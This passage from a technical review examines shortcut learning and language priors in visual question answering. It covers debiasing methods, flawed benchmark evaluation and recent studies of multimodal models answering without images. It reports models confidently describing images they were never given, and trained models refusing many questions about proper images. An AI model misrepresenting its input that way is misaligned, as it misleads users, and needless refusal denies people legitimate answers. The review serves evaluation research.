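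Puli and colleagues tested one text-only task, in which a model decides whether an online comment is toxic and mentions of certain groups of people serve as the shortcut. On the lowest-scoring combination of label and group, standard training scored 60.1%, and the losses that limit margins scored between 67.8% and 69.9%. Margins therefore matter for text as well, though this task does not require a model to relate two texts.

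The work on competing inputs is the least applicable to language models. Wang's and Wu's networks process each input in its own branch, and the branches learn at different speeds. A language model usually processes the story and the ending with the same weights, so it has no separate story branch that could learn more slowly.

### From artificial data to real questions

The clearest demonstrations of simplicity bias depend on features that the experimenters defined. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can readily count how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate photographs with a clock from those without one. The opening words of a question are plausibly a simpler feature than the presence of a clock, but that is a judgement rather than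 a measurement.

The artificial experiments also produce a more extreme result than the real datasets do. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored every complex feature, whereas real question-answering models of the same period made considerable use of the photograph. LXMERT, for example, lost about 30 points on VQA v2 when Hessel and Lee removed the interaction between picture and text. Much of this difference is probably due to how reliable the shortcuts were. Shah and colleagues' simple feature was right at least 95% of the time, while the best question-only model on the original VQA data scored 50%. That model made so many errors that using the photograph as well could still reduce the loss substantially.

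The theories should therefore hold best for question types with very predictable answers, and the early VQA results partly fit this prediction. Adding the photograph raised accuracy on "what color" questions but not on "is there" questions. The exception is "how many" questions, where the photograph lowered accuracy even though the answers are much harder to predict and the loss therefore gives a large reward for counting. The explanation here is low availability rather than a small reward, since the model's image features were of little use for counting.

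The GQA model that Kervadec and colleagues gave a correct list of objects instead of the photograph supports the same conclusion. The language prior in its training data was as strong as before, and only the availability of the visual facts had changed.

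## Attempts to train the shortcut away

If language priors cause the failures on VQA-CP, a model that cannot use them should rely on the picture instead. Debiasing methods test this by changing the training procedure or data to block a known shortcut. A higher score on VQA-CP only partly confirms the idea, because a model can also improve its score just by giving the common training answers less often.

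### A branch that sees only the question

Most of the early methods attach a question-only branch to an ordinary model during training. This small network predicts the answer without the picture, and the researchers remove it before the test.

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, use the branch as an opponent. The main model's encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, and the branch tries to predict the answer from that list. Training adjusts the branch to lower its own loss, L_Q. It adjusts the encoder to minimise

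L_VQA − λ × L_Q

where L_VQA is the main model's loss and λ sets the strength of the second term. The minus sign pushes the encoder towards lists that are useless to the branch but still let the main model answer with the help of the picture. A further term rewards the encoder when the branch is uncertain and the main model is confident.

If λ is too large, the encoder also loses useful information, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a colour. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) describes a model trained this way that answered "beach" when the question called for an animal. The model also had trouble with a question that depended on knowing that mustard is yellow, a language prior worth keeping.

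Adversarial training removed information from the question encoding. A question-only classifier that used the encoding of SAN, an attention model, scored 24.8% on the VQA-CP training set when SAN was trained normally and 13.9% when it was trained adversarially. SAN's own test score rose from 25.0% to 33.3%. The stronger UpDown model gained only 1.4 points, because its score rose sharply on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1% to 35.5% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers.

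### How the prior changes the weight of a banana

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, leave the encoding alone and change how much the model learns from each example. They first train a bias-only model, which sees just the type of question and gives each answer a probability b. Then they train the main model, whose probabilities are p, on the combined prediction

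p̂(answer) ∝ p(answer) × b(answer)

The loss depends on p̂, but only the main model changes, and at test time it answers alone.

Suppose 80 of 100 training bananas are yellow and 20 are green, and b matches these frequencies. The main model has no opinion yet and gives each colour a probability of 0.5, so p̂ is 0.8 for yellow and 0.2 for green. The gradient in this table is the strength with which one example pushes the main model towards the right answer:

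| Banana | Loss, ordinary training | Loss with b | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Green | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In ordinary training, the yellow-banana examples push the model towards "yellow" with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the green-banana examples push it away with a total strength of 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the model learns the prior. With b, both totals are 16 and cancel. The main model can still lower its loss by telling the two colours apart, but no longer by favouring yellow in general.

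This simple product raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP only from 39.2% to 39.9%. It assumes that, for any given answer, the bias is unrelated to everything else in the input. In practice the main model may be able to tell when the bias-only model is unreliable, and then it learns to compensate for that model's errors. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model decide how far to trust the prior on each example:

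p̂(answer) ∝ p(answer) × b(answer)^g

This is the learned-mixin method. The exponent g comes from the main model's last hidden layer and cannot be negative. It was 5.61 for the training question "How many animals?" with the answer "2", and 0.17 for "How many birds?" with the answer "17". In the banana example, a g of 5.61 would turn the prior's odds of 4 to 1 into about 2,400 to 1, and the main model would learn almost nothing from a typical banana. A g of 0.17 would turn them into about 1.3 to 1, and the model would learn nearly as usual.

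The score rose to 48.7%. However, a model can defeat the method by setting g, the weight on the prior, to zero and learning the prior as part of its own prediction, p. Adding a penalty that keeps the prior's contribution far from uniform discourages this and raised the score to 52.1%.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, train the branch and the main model together. The branch produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the mask multiplies the main model's scores before they become probabilities:

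p̂ = softmax(scores × mask)

In the RUBi paper's banana example, the mask lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. RUBi raised the base model's score on VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1%. As a control, the base model was also trained on a sample in which the answers to each type of question were equally common. It scored 42.1%, so balancing the answers achieved about two fifths of RUBi's gain.

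Cadene and colleagues also compared the regions their models attend to with the regions people found relevant. On the original VQA data, RUBi raised the correlation between the two from 0.431 to 0.443 for their base model and lowered it from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDown. Any improvement in where the models attend was very small.

### Pictures and questions with the evidence removed

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, change the training data instead. Take the question "What color is the man's tie?", with the answer "green". They make a new example in four steps:

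1. A program selects the objects in the photograph whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. It measures how strongly a small change in each object's features would affect the probability of "green", and marks the most influential objects as critical.
3. It hides the critical objects, here the tie, and keeps the rest of the photograph.
4. It shows the model only the critical objects. Any correct answers that the model can give from these alone are no longer correct for the photograph without them.

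The target for the new example is then effectively "not green". A second procedure hides an important word in the question, such as "tie", and assigns the target in the same way. The labels require no human work, but they depend on the model being trained. If that model does not yet use the tie, the program may hide something else.

The counterfactual examples raised plain UpDown's score on VQA-CP by only 1.5 points, from 39.7% to 41.2%, but raised the score by 6.5 points when added to the learned-mixin method with its penalty. The examples therefore did little by themselves to make the model use the picture.

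### Scores on both tests

Chen and colleagues collected results on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2, with each method trained separately for each test. All the methods build on the UpDown model except RUBi, whose base model scored 38.46% on VQA-CP v2 and 63.10% on VQA v2 with ordinary training.

| Training | VQA-CP, all | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, number | VQA-CP, other | VQA v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
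| Ordinary | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 | 81.18 |
| Adversarial branch | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 | 79.84 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 | – |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 | 61.64 | 77.85 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty and counterfactual examples | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 | 73.25 |

All the methods lose accuracy on VQA v2. Some loss is reasonable, since the prior is the best guess when a picture is unclear. The size of the loss also varies between runs. When Chen and colleagues applied RUBi to UpDown themselves, the combined model scored 45.23% on VQA-CP and only 50.56% on VQA v2.

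They treat a small gap between the two test scores as a sign of low bias, and their last method has a gap of less than 1 point. But the gap also shrinks when the VQA v2 score falls, and the two scores come from models trained on different data.

The recovery varies by question type. With ordinary training, UpDown scores 55.66% on "other" questions in VQA v2 and 9.6 points lower in VQA-CP, and the best method in the table recovers only 2.2 of those points. On yes/no questions, the same method more than recovers the loss, scoring 84.37% on VQA-CP. That is higher than ordinary UpDown scores on VQA v2, and 11 points higher than the method itself scores on VQA v2. The comparison is rough because the two tests contain different questions, but better use of the picture is unlikely to explain such an uneven recovery.

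### Answering the opposite

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that because VQA-CP nearly reverses the answer frequencies between the training and test sets, a method that steers a model away from the common training answers also steers it towards the common test answers.

One baseline gets no image and uses the question only to identify its type. It picks answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their training frequencies. Suppose 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "no" and 90% of the test answers are "yes". The baseline answers "yes" 90% of the time and scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

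On the real VQA-CP test, the guesser scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions. The highest scores among the nine published methods in the paper's comparison were 72.78% and 31.12%. Chen and colleagues' method, which is not in that comparison, scored only 1.1 and 0.1 points higher than the guesser on these two types. Those scores don't prove that their model guesses, but they aren't evidence that it uses the image either. On "other" questions, which have many possible answers, the guesser scored almost zero.

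Teney and colleagues also criticise how researchers chose their models. VQA-CP has no validation set, so many used the test score to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This can favour reversed answers even if nobody intends it. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty on the test set, which they called an important caveat.

Retraining on VQA v2 to measure ordinary accuracy hides the damage, because yes and no are much more evenly balanced there and a method that reverses the prior has little to reverse. Teney and colleagues showed this with a simple method of their own, which pairs training questions with random pictures and penalises the model for still giving the right answer. They held out 8,000 VQA-CP training examples to test the same trained model on familiar statistics. These are the overall scores in per cent:

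| Training | VQA-CP test | Held-out VQA-CP training examples | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| Random pictures, strong penalty | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

The usual check shows a loss of 2.7 points, while the model that made the gain on VQA-CP had lost 10.5.

Teney and colleagues recommend focusing on "other" questions, where reversing the prior helps much less. When they trained and tested only on these, a milder version of their penalty raised the VQA-CP score from 46.0% to 47.9% but lowered the score on held-out training examples from 59.1% to 56.9%. A method that learns from contrasting examples raised both scores by about 1.4 points. Some debiasing therefore seems to improve generalisation, but by much less than the overall scores suggested.

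### Pointing the model at the wrong regions

Two other methods, HINT and SCR, are meant to improve grounding directly. They use records of which parts of a picture people consider relevant to a question, and measure how strongly each region affects the probability of an answer. HINT penalises the model when the regions' ranking by influence differs from their ranking by human relevance. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region supports the correct answer more strongly than an important one.

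Both raise UpDown's score on VQA-CP by 8 or 9 points. To find out why, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In another they assigned random scores. The figures are averages over five runs, in per cent:

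| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDown) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The differences between the kinds of region are not statistically significant. This alone does not show that they are equal, but a 0.2-point difference is too small to explain an 8-point gain. On VQA v2, HINT and SCR with relevant regions both lowered the score from 64.4% to 61.3%.

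Shrestha and colleagues propose that any training that disturbs the learned prior will raise the VQA-CP score. They tested this with an extra loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

loss = loss against the correct answers + λ × loss against all zeros

Fine-tuning with this loss on a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%. The extra term contains no information about the picture, so it cannot train the model to use the relevant parts of it.

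They add that a grounded model would also improve on the training set, whereas all these methods lowered training accuracy. This argument is weaker, because a model that stops using a helpful prior may lose training accuracy even if it relies more on the image. The experiment with the wrong regions does not depend on this argument.

HINT slightly improved grounding. Training with relevant regions raised the correlation between the model's sensitivity and human relevance from 0.01 to 0.10, higher than with random or irrelevant regions. Still, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of the model's correct answers.

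In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) reply that these methods never had a fair test. The image features often lack the information that the human records refer to, for instance because the object detector misidentified something, so the model cannot use it. Reich and Schultz found the methods much more effective after correcting for this. Their result supports the idea of training a model to look in the right place, and is consistent with Kervadec and colleagues' finding that a model given a correct list of objects depends little on common answers. The earlier gains still cannot be credited to looking in the right place, because they appeared even with random regions.

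### A shortcut planted on purpose

Clark and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on natural language inference, where a model decides how two sentences relate. In training, they put a digit before the second sentence, and this digit indicated the correct label 80% of the time. In the test the digit was random, so a model could not gain by reversing what it had learned.

A model with ordinary training scored 69.4% on this test, and one trained only with random digits scored 78.9%. The learned-mixin method, without the penalty that needed tuning, scored 76.3%, recovering about 70% of the difference. On data where the digit was still informative, its score fell from 86.5% to 81.4%, as expected if the model had stopped relying on the digit. In this test, blocking the shortcut largely restored the other ways of solving the task.

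But the experimenters knew exactly what the shortcut was, and their bias-only model captured all of it. Small departures from these conditions can cause problems. In another version, a second digit showed when the first was unreliable. The model trained with the simple product of p and b gave the label indicated by the unreliable digit an average probability of 22.5%, below the neutral 33%, because it had learned to go against the shortcut instead of ignoring it. The learned-mixin method avoided this, with an average of 34.5%.

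### Keeping the questions that need the video

Recent work on general-purpose models uses a cruder form of reweighting, which discards the questions that a model can answer from the text alone. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 263,071 questions about videos and images from a popular collection for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. They gave GPT-5-mini each question and its answer options without the video or image, and kept the 69.1% of questions that it got wrong.

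They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying them to imitate. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three video benchmarks, with 64 frames per video. The last column covers only the questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text:

| Post-training | All questions | Questions that need the video |
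|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| On all the data | 53.3 | 42.9 |
| On the filtered data | 59.5 | 47.9 |

Post-training on the filtered data gave a score 6.2 points higher than post-training on the full data, but only 2.3 points higher than no post-training. With 16 and 32 frames, the advantages over the full data were 4.8 and 4.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the text-answerable questions, which they think teach a model to rely on language. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because their full-data model, Video-R1, is an earlier system whose training also included a supervised stage. On the MMVU benchmark, a version of Qwen with only supervised fine-tuning scores 7.2 points below the original model with 64 frames, and Video-R1 scores 9.4 points below it, so the supervised stage may be responsible for part of the loss. A random selection of the same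 size, like the one Brown and colleagues used to check their pruning, would also have helped isolate the cause.

Training on the filtered data evidently produced a better model than training on the full data, but the gain extends to questions that don't need the video. With 64 frames, the advantage is 6.2 points on all questions and 5.0 on those that need the video, and the pattern is the same with 16 and 32 frames. If the filter worked by making the model use the video more, the gain should be greatest on the questions that need it.

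### Training a model to decline

All these methods train models only on questions with a suitable picture, so the models never learn what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues, who argued that the ordinary loss barely separates using the image from ignoring it, also tried to fix this gap in training. They targeted mirages, in which a model is given a blank or unrelated image but answers as if it showed what the question asks about.

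Their training has two stages. The first compares the question with its correct image and four wrong ones. If s₀ is the similarity between the question and the correct image, and s₁ to s₄ are the similarities to the wrong ones, the loss is

−log [exp(s₀/0.2) / (exp(s₀/0.2) + … + exp(s₄/0.2))]

The first stage trains only the part of the model that converts image features into input for the language model. In the second stage, the language model receives each of 3,000 questions four times, once each with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

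Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten models, using several random seeds for some, which produced 15 trained versions. An AI judge estimated the mirage rate, the share of questions with blank or wrong images that the model answered as if the image were suitable. The rate fell in every version, with a range of 0.450 to 0.882 before training and 0.029 to 0.181 after. The judge agrees only moderately with people and tends to overestimate mirages, but it ranked the five versions that people also checked in the same order as they did.

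The training also makes models refuse more questions about proper images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on these questions rose from 0.026 to between 0.035 and 0.250, depending on the seed. The seeds with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 0.029, but it refused 44% of questions about proper images, and its accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.359.

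The first stage contributed less than its theory suggests. Used alone, it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 0.450 to 0.726. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the image cannot minimise the ordinary loss combined with a certain contrast between images. However, the proof applies to a contrast of answer probabilities, while their recipe contrasts similarities. When they trained with the contrast from the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

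The second stage did most of the work, and what it taught depended closely on the examples. These results are for Qwen on a smaller development set:

| Images in second-stage training | Mirage rate, blank | Mirage rate, wrong image, same domain | Mirage rate, wrong image, other domain | Refusals on proper images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Proper only | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 |
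| Proper and blank | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 |
| All four kinds | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 |

When trained only on correct images, the model answered almost everything. Adding blank images to the training data taught it to decline when the image was blank, but it still answered over 90% of the time when given the wrong image. The model could decline blank images by detecting a black rectangle. This is also a shortcut, because it fails on wrong images, where checking the image against the question would still work.

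### Declining and looking are different skills

A model that declines to answer when the image is missing may still not use the image to choose its answer when there is one. For example, a model could answer "yellow" whenever a picture contains a banana and decline otherwise. It would correctly decline on blank pictures and pictures of trucks, but it would be wrong about every green banana, because it would use the picture only to decide whether to answer and would take the answer from the language prior.

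Ahmed and colleagues' own comparisons show that a low mirage rate is possible without any change in how a model arrives at its answers. They put a filter in front of the original Qwen model, which they left unchanged. The filter used SigLIP, a network that scores how well an image and a text match, to block questions that did not seem to fit their images. It lowered the mirage rate to 0.060, the same as a trained version's, with slightly fewer refusals on proper images. However, the trained version gave more correct answers on those images, 45% against 38%, and on most of the other models training reduced mirages more than the filter did at equal refusal rates.

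A better test asks the same question about two pictures that it fits but that have different answers, as VQA v2 does. The nearest equivalent in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments is HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to check whether answers depend on what the image shows. Qwen's accuracy on it was 0.562 before training and 0.567 after, a difference well within sampling error.

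## General-purpose models tested without the image or the story

The older models mostly learned each task from the dataset's own training examples, but a general-purpose model may never have trained on the dataset used to test it. If it answers correctly without the image, it may be using general knowledge. The question and its answer may also have been in its training data, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Or it may have learned patterns that many tests share, such as the way people write wrong options.

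A general-purpose model that answers correctly without the image may be using general knowledge or a memorised answer. The difference matters because only general knowledge also helps with new questions, but a blind test doesn't show which one the model used. Blind tests are still better suited to general-purpose models, which routinely receive text without images, than to older ones.

### Descriptions of missing images

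In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named the "mirage effect", in which a model describes an image it was not given and expresses no doubt. They sent models 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, with no image attached. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other response counted as a mirage.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all from 2025), produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate in a missing image. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Chat interfaces produced fewer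 mirages than direct access to the models, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed that difference.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found similar mirage rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, in 14 models on questions from ten domains. Ahmed and colleagues showed that training can lower the rate, but it also makes models refuse more often when the image is there.

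In a mirage, a model misrepresents the input it was given. Its answer may still be right, so accuracy is a separate measurement.

### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological. They ran each benchmark with its images and again without them, keeping the same prompt, and calculated

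mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models each kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across the six benchmarks. The share kept on each benchmark, averaged over the models, ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

The formula does not correct for chance. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images in the version they used. A model that scores 75% with the images and tosses a coin without them gets a mirage score of 50/75 = 67%, although the text has told it nothing. A fairer ratio subtracts the chance score c from both accuracies:

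corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate both ratios on three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects and has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy, and both have five. All figures are in per cent:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
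|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
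| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

The correction lowers every score by 11 to 22 points. The corrected scores are still high, particularly on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. The table conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that in every case models scored more without images than they gained from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The figures may come from different runs.

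Gemini-3-Pro has the highest accuracy of the three models with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. If its high scores came mainly from leaked questions or text patterns, it would probably do well without the images too.

The prompts affect the blind scores. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they told the model that it must select an answer, so a confident reply is little evidence of whether the model would otherwise have declined. They also named the dataset, and Asadi and colleagues found that this raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suspect that the name helps the model draw on the dataset's patterns or on leaked questions, which is plausible because the name gives no information about what is in a particular picture.

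### Asking the model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with their own procedure by testing GPT-5.1 on the same three benchmarks. In guess mode, they added an instruction telling the model that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess with a reason.

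Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did worse in guess mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways, and that it exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it behaves as if an image were present.

The drop is good evidence that a guessing prompt can underestimate how many questions a model can answer blind. It is weaker evidence that the model works in two different ways, because the extra instruction also changed what the model had to write, and a model told to guess may do less reasoning before it answers. The comparison covers only one model.

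### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a partial-input model to find out how much a benchmark's wording can reveal. They removed the images from ReXVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions. On the held-out test, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

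Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct came out about nine months before ReXVQA. A model this small is also unlikely to contain more medical knowledge than the frontier models. Its advantage most likely came from the 100,000 practice questions, which the radiologists did not have. The model could learn from them how ReXVQA's questions and options predict the answers.

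The result therefore shows that ReXVQA is highly exploitable, but not that the frontier models exploited it. Their lower scores suggest that they exploited it less than the small model did.

### Removing every question that some model answered blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter then discards every question that at least one of them got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional further step also discards questions that a trained text-only model can answer, but they did not use it here. These are the results in per cent:

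| Benchmark | Questions removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3 | 41.1 | 39.1 | 52.3 | 20 |
| MicroVQA | 77.0 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 23.2 | 20 |

Much of B-Clean's removal would happen even on a benchmark where every question needs its image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. With four options, the figure is 58%. B-Clean would discard all of these questions.

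The MicroVQA figures suggest that lucky guesses are common among the discarded questions. If the three models' correct answers without the image were independent of each other, the filter would have removed 79% of the questions, and it removed 77%. Questions that can be worked out without the image should tend to be answered correctly by several models at once, which would make the correct answers overlap and reduce the total removed. The overlap is greater on MMMU-Pro, where independence would give 85% and the filter removed 75%.

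The remaining questions are also a biased sample. B-Clean keeps a question only if every model's blind answer was wrong, so a disproportionate share of the questions it keeps have wording that suggests a wrong answer. If one of these models ignored the images and repeated its blind answers, it would score zero, well below chance. Questions with a wrong answer key also tend to remain, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong with or without the image.

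This can explain how GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. It answered 37 of the 240 remaining questions correctly, and guessing would get 48, give or take 6, so bad luck could account for part of the shortfall. Either way, the score does not mean that GPT-5.1 gets no information from microscope images.

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute and recommend using them to rank the models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but by 1.1 and 2.0 points on about 500 questions each, which is within sampling error. The disappearance of GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative. Comparing B-Clean with random removal, as Brown and colleagues did for their own filter, would not be enough, because the bias lies in which questions B-Clean keeps. Paired pictures like those in VQA v2 avoid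 this bias.

### Blind tests of models from 2026

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on 28 models, including several from the second half of 2026. Their benchmark has 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. Before the test, they removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text alone.

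Every model scored lower without the images, and mean accuracy fell 14.5 points, from 35.5% to 21.0%. For ten of the models, the two runs also differed in details such as option format. The other 18 lost about 17 points on average, so these differences did not cause the gap. In only 9.2% of cases, the output was a statement that the image was missing rather than an answer.

That average hides large differences between models. The last column of this table is calculated from the others and gives accuracy on the questions where the model did not decline for lack of an image. All figures are in per cent:

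| Model | With images | Without images | Declined because the image was missing | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5 | 37 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 26 |

Gemini 4 Argon loses 23.5 points without the images and GPT-6 Astra loses 33.8. Astra declined almost half the questions, and declined questions count as wrong, so its larger loss doesn't show that it relies more on images. On the questions it answered, it was right more often than Argon, perhaps because it declined the ones that most needed the image. A test of how much the text reveals should require an answer to every question, but models should be allowed to decline when the test is whether they notice a missing image. Han and colleagues' prompt asked for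 an answer, so their 9.2% probably underestimates how often the models could recognise that an image was missing.

Asadi and colleagues observed that newer versions of a model can have higher mirage rates. Han and colleagues' figures show no general trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to answer 13.1% of the time and its GPT-6 Astra 48.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 1.3% of the time and its Gemini 4 Argon 0.8%. Developers' choices seem to matter more than general capability.

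The blind scores are also hard to compare with those on the older benchmarks. Some of Han and colleagues' questions are multiple choice and others ask for a number or a short answer, so no single chance level applies. Claude Opus 5.5's scores are especially hard to interpret because the model returned empty refusals to 500 questions even when it was given the images.

#### Exam questions reduced to their options

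Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, used 286 questions with images and 480 text-only questions from Polish specialist medical exams, each with five options. When GPT-5.6-sol, a model from 2026, received only the options, without the questions themselves, it chose the right one for 42.9% of the text-only questions, compared with 20% expected by chance.

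One of their example questions shows how this can happen without leakage. It shows a head scan and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and the fifth gives the usual cause of bleeding beneath that membrane. Someone with enough medical knowledge can pick the odd one out without seeing the scan or the question, even if they can't read scans.

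GPT-5.6-sol scored 79.0% on the questions with images when it received the whole input, and about 68% without the images. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that remains without the images, would be 86%. The model clearly used the images where they mattered most, but this is hard to see from the overall score because half the questions contain substantial clinical information in the text. Pokrywka and colleagues sorted the questions by how much they depend on the image. On the 140 that depend mainly on it, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 73.6% when the model received the image. On the other 146, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 84.2%.

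Pokrywka and colleagues report that all the models did worse on the image-dependent questions even when given the images, and conclude that the models rely more on text than on visual evidence. Those questions may also be harder for other reasons. Human candidates did equally well on the text-only questions and the ones with images, but that comparison does not separate the image-dependent questions from the others with images.

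### What happens when the image is there

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal values of two open models from 2025, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, it said it could not answer. They then reworded questions to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same wording but opposite labels.

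A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, predicted the label from the run with the image. Its accuracy on three benchmarks was 57% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the response scored 45% to 67%. The internal values seem to carry some information about the label beyond what is in the words, though sometimes only a little.

Another probe reached up to 97%, but it used the difference between the values with and without the image. In the non-mirage cases, the run without the image produced a statement that the image was missing, so this probe had nearly direct access to the label.

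The label is also uncertain. A model that answers "yellow" without a photograph will give the same answer when shown a yellow banana, even if it bases the second answer on the photograph.

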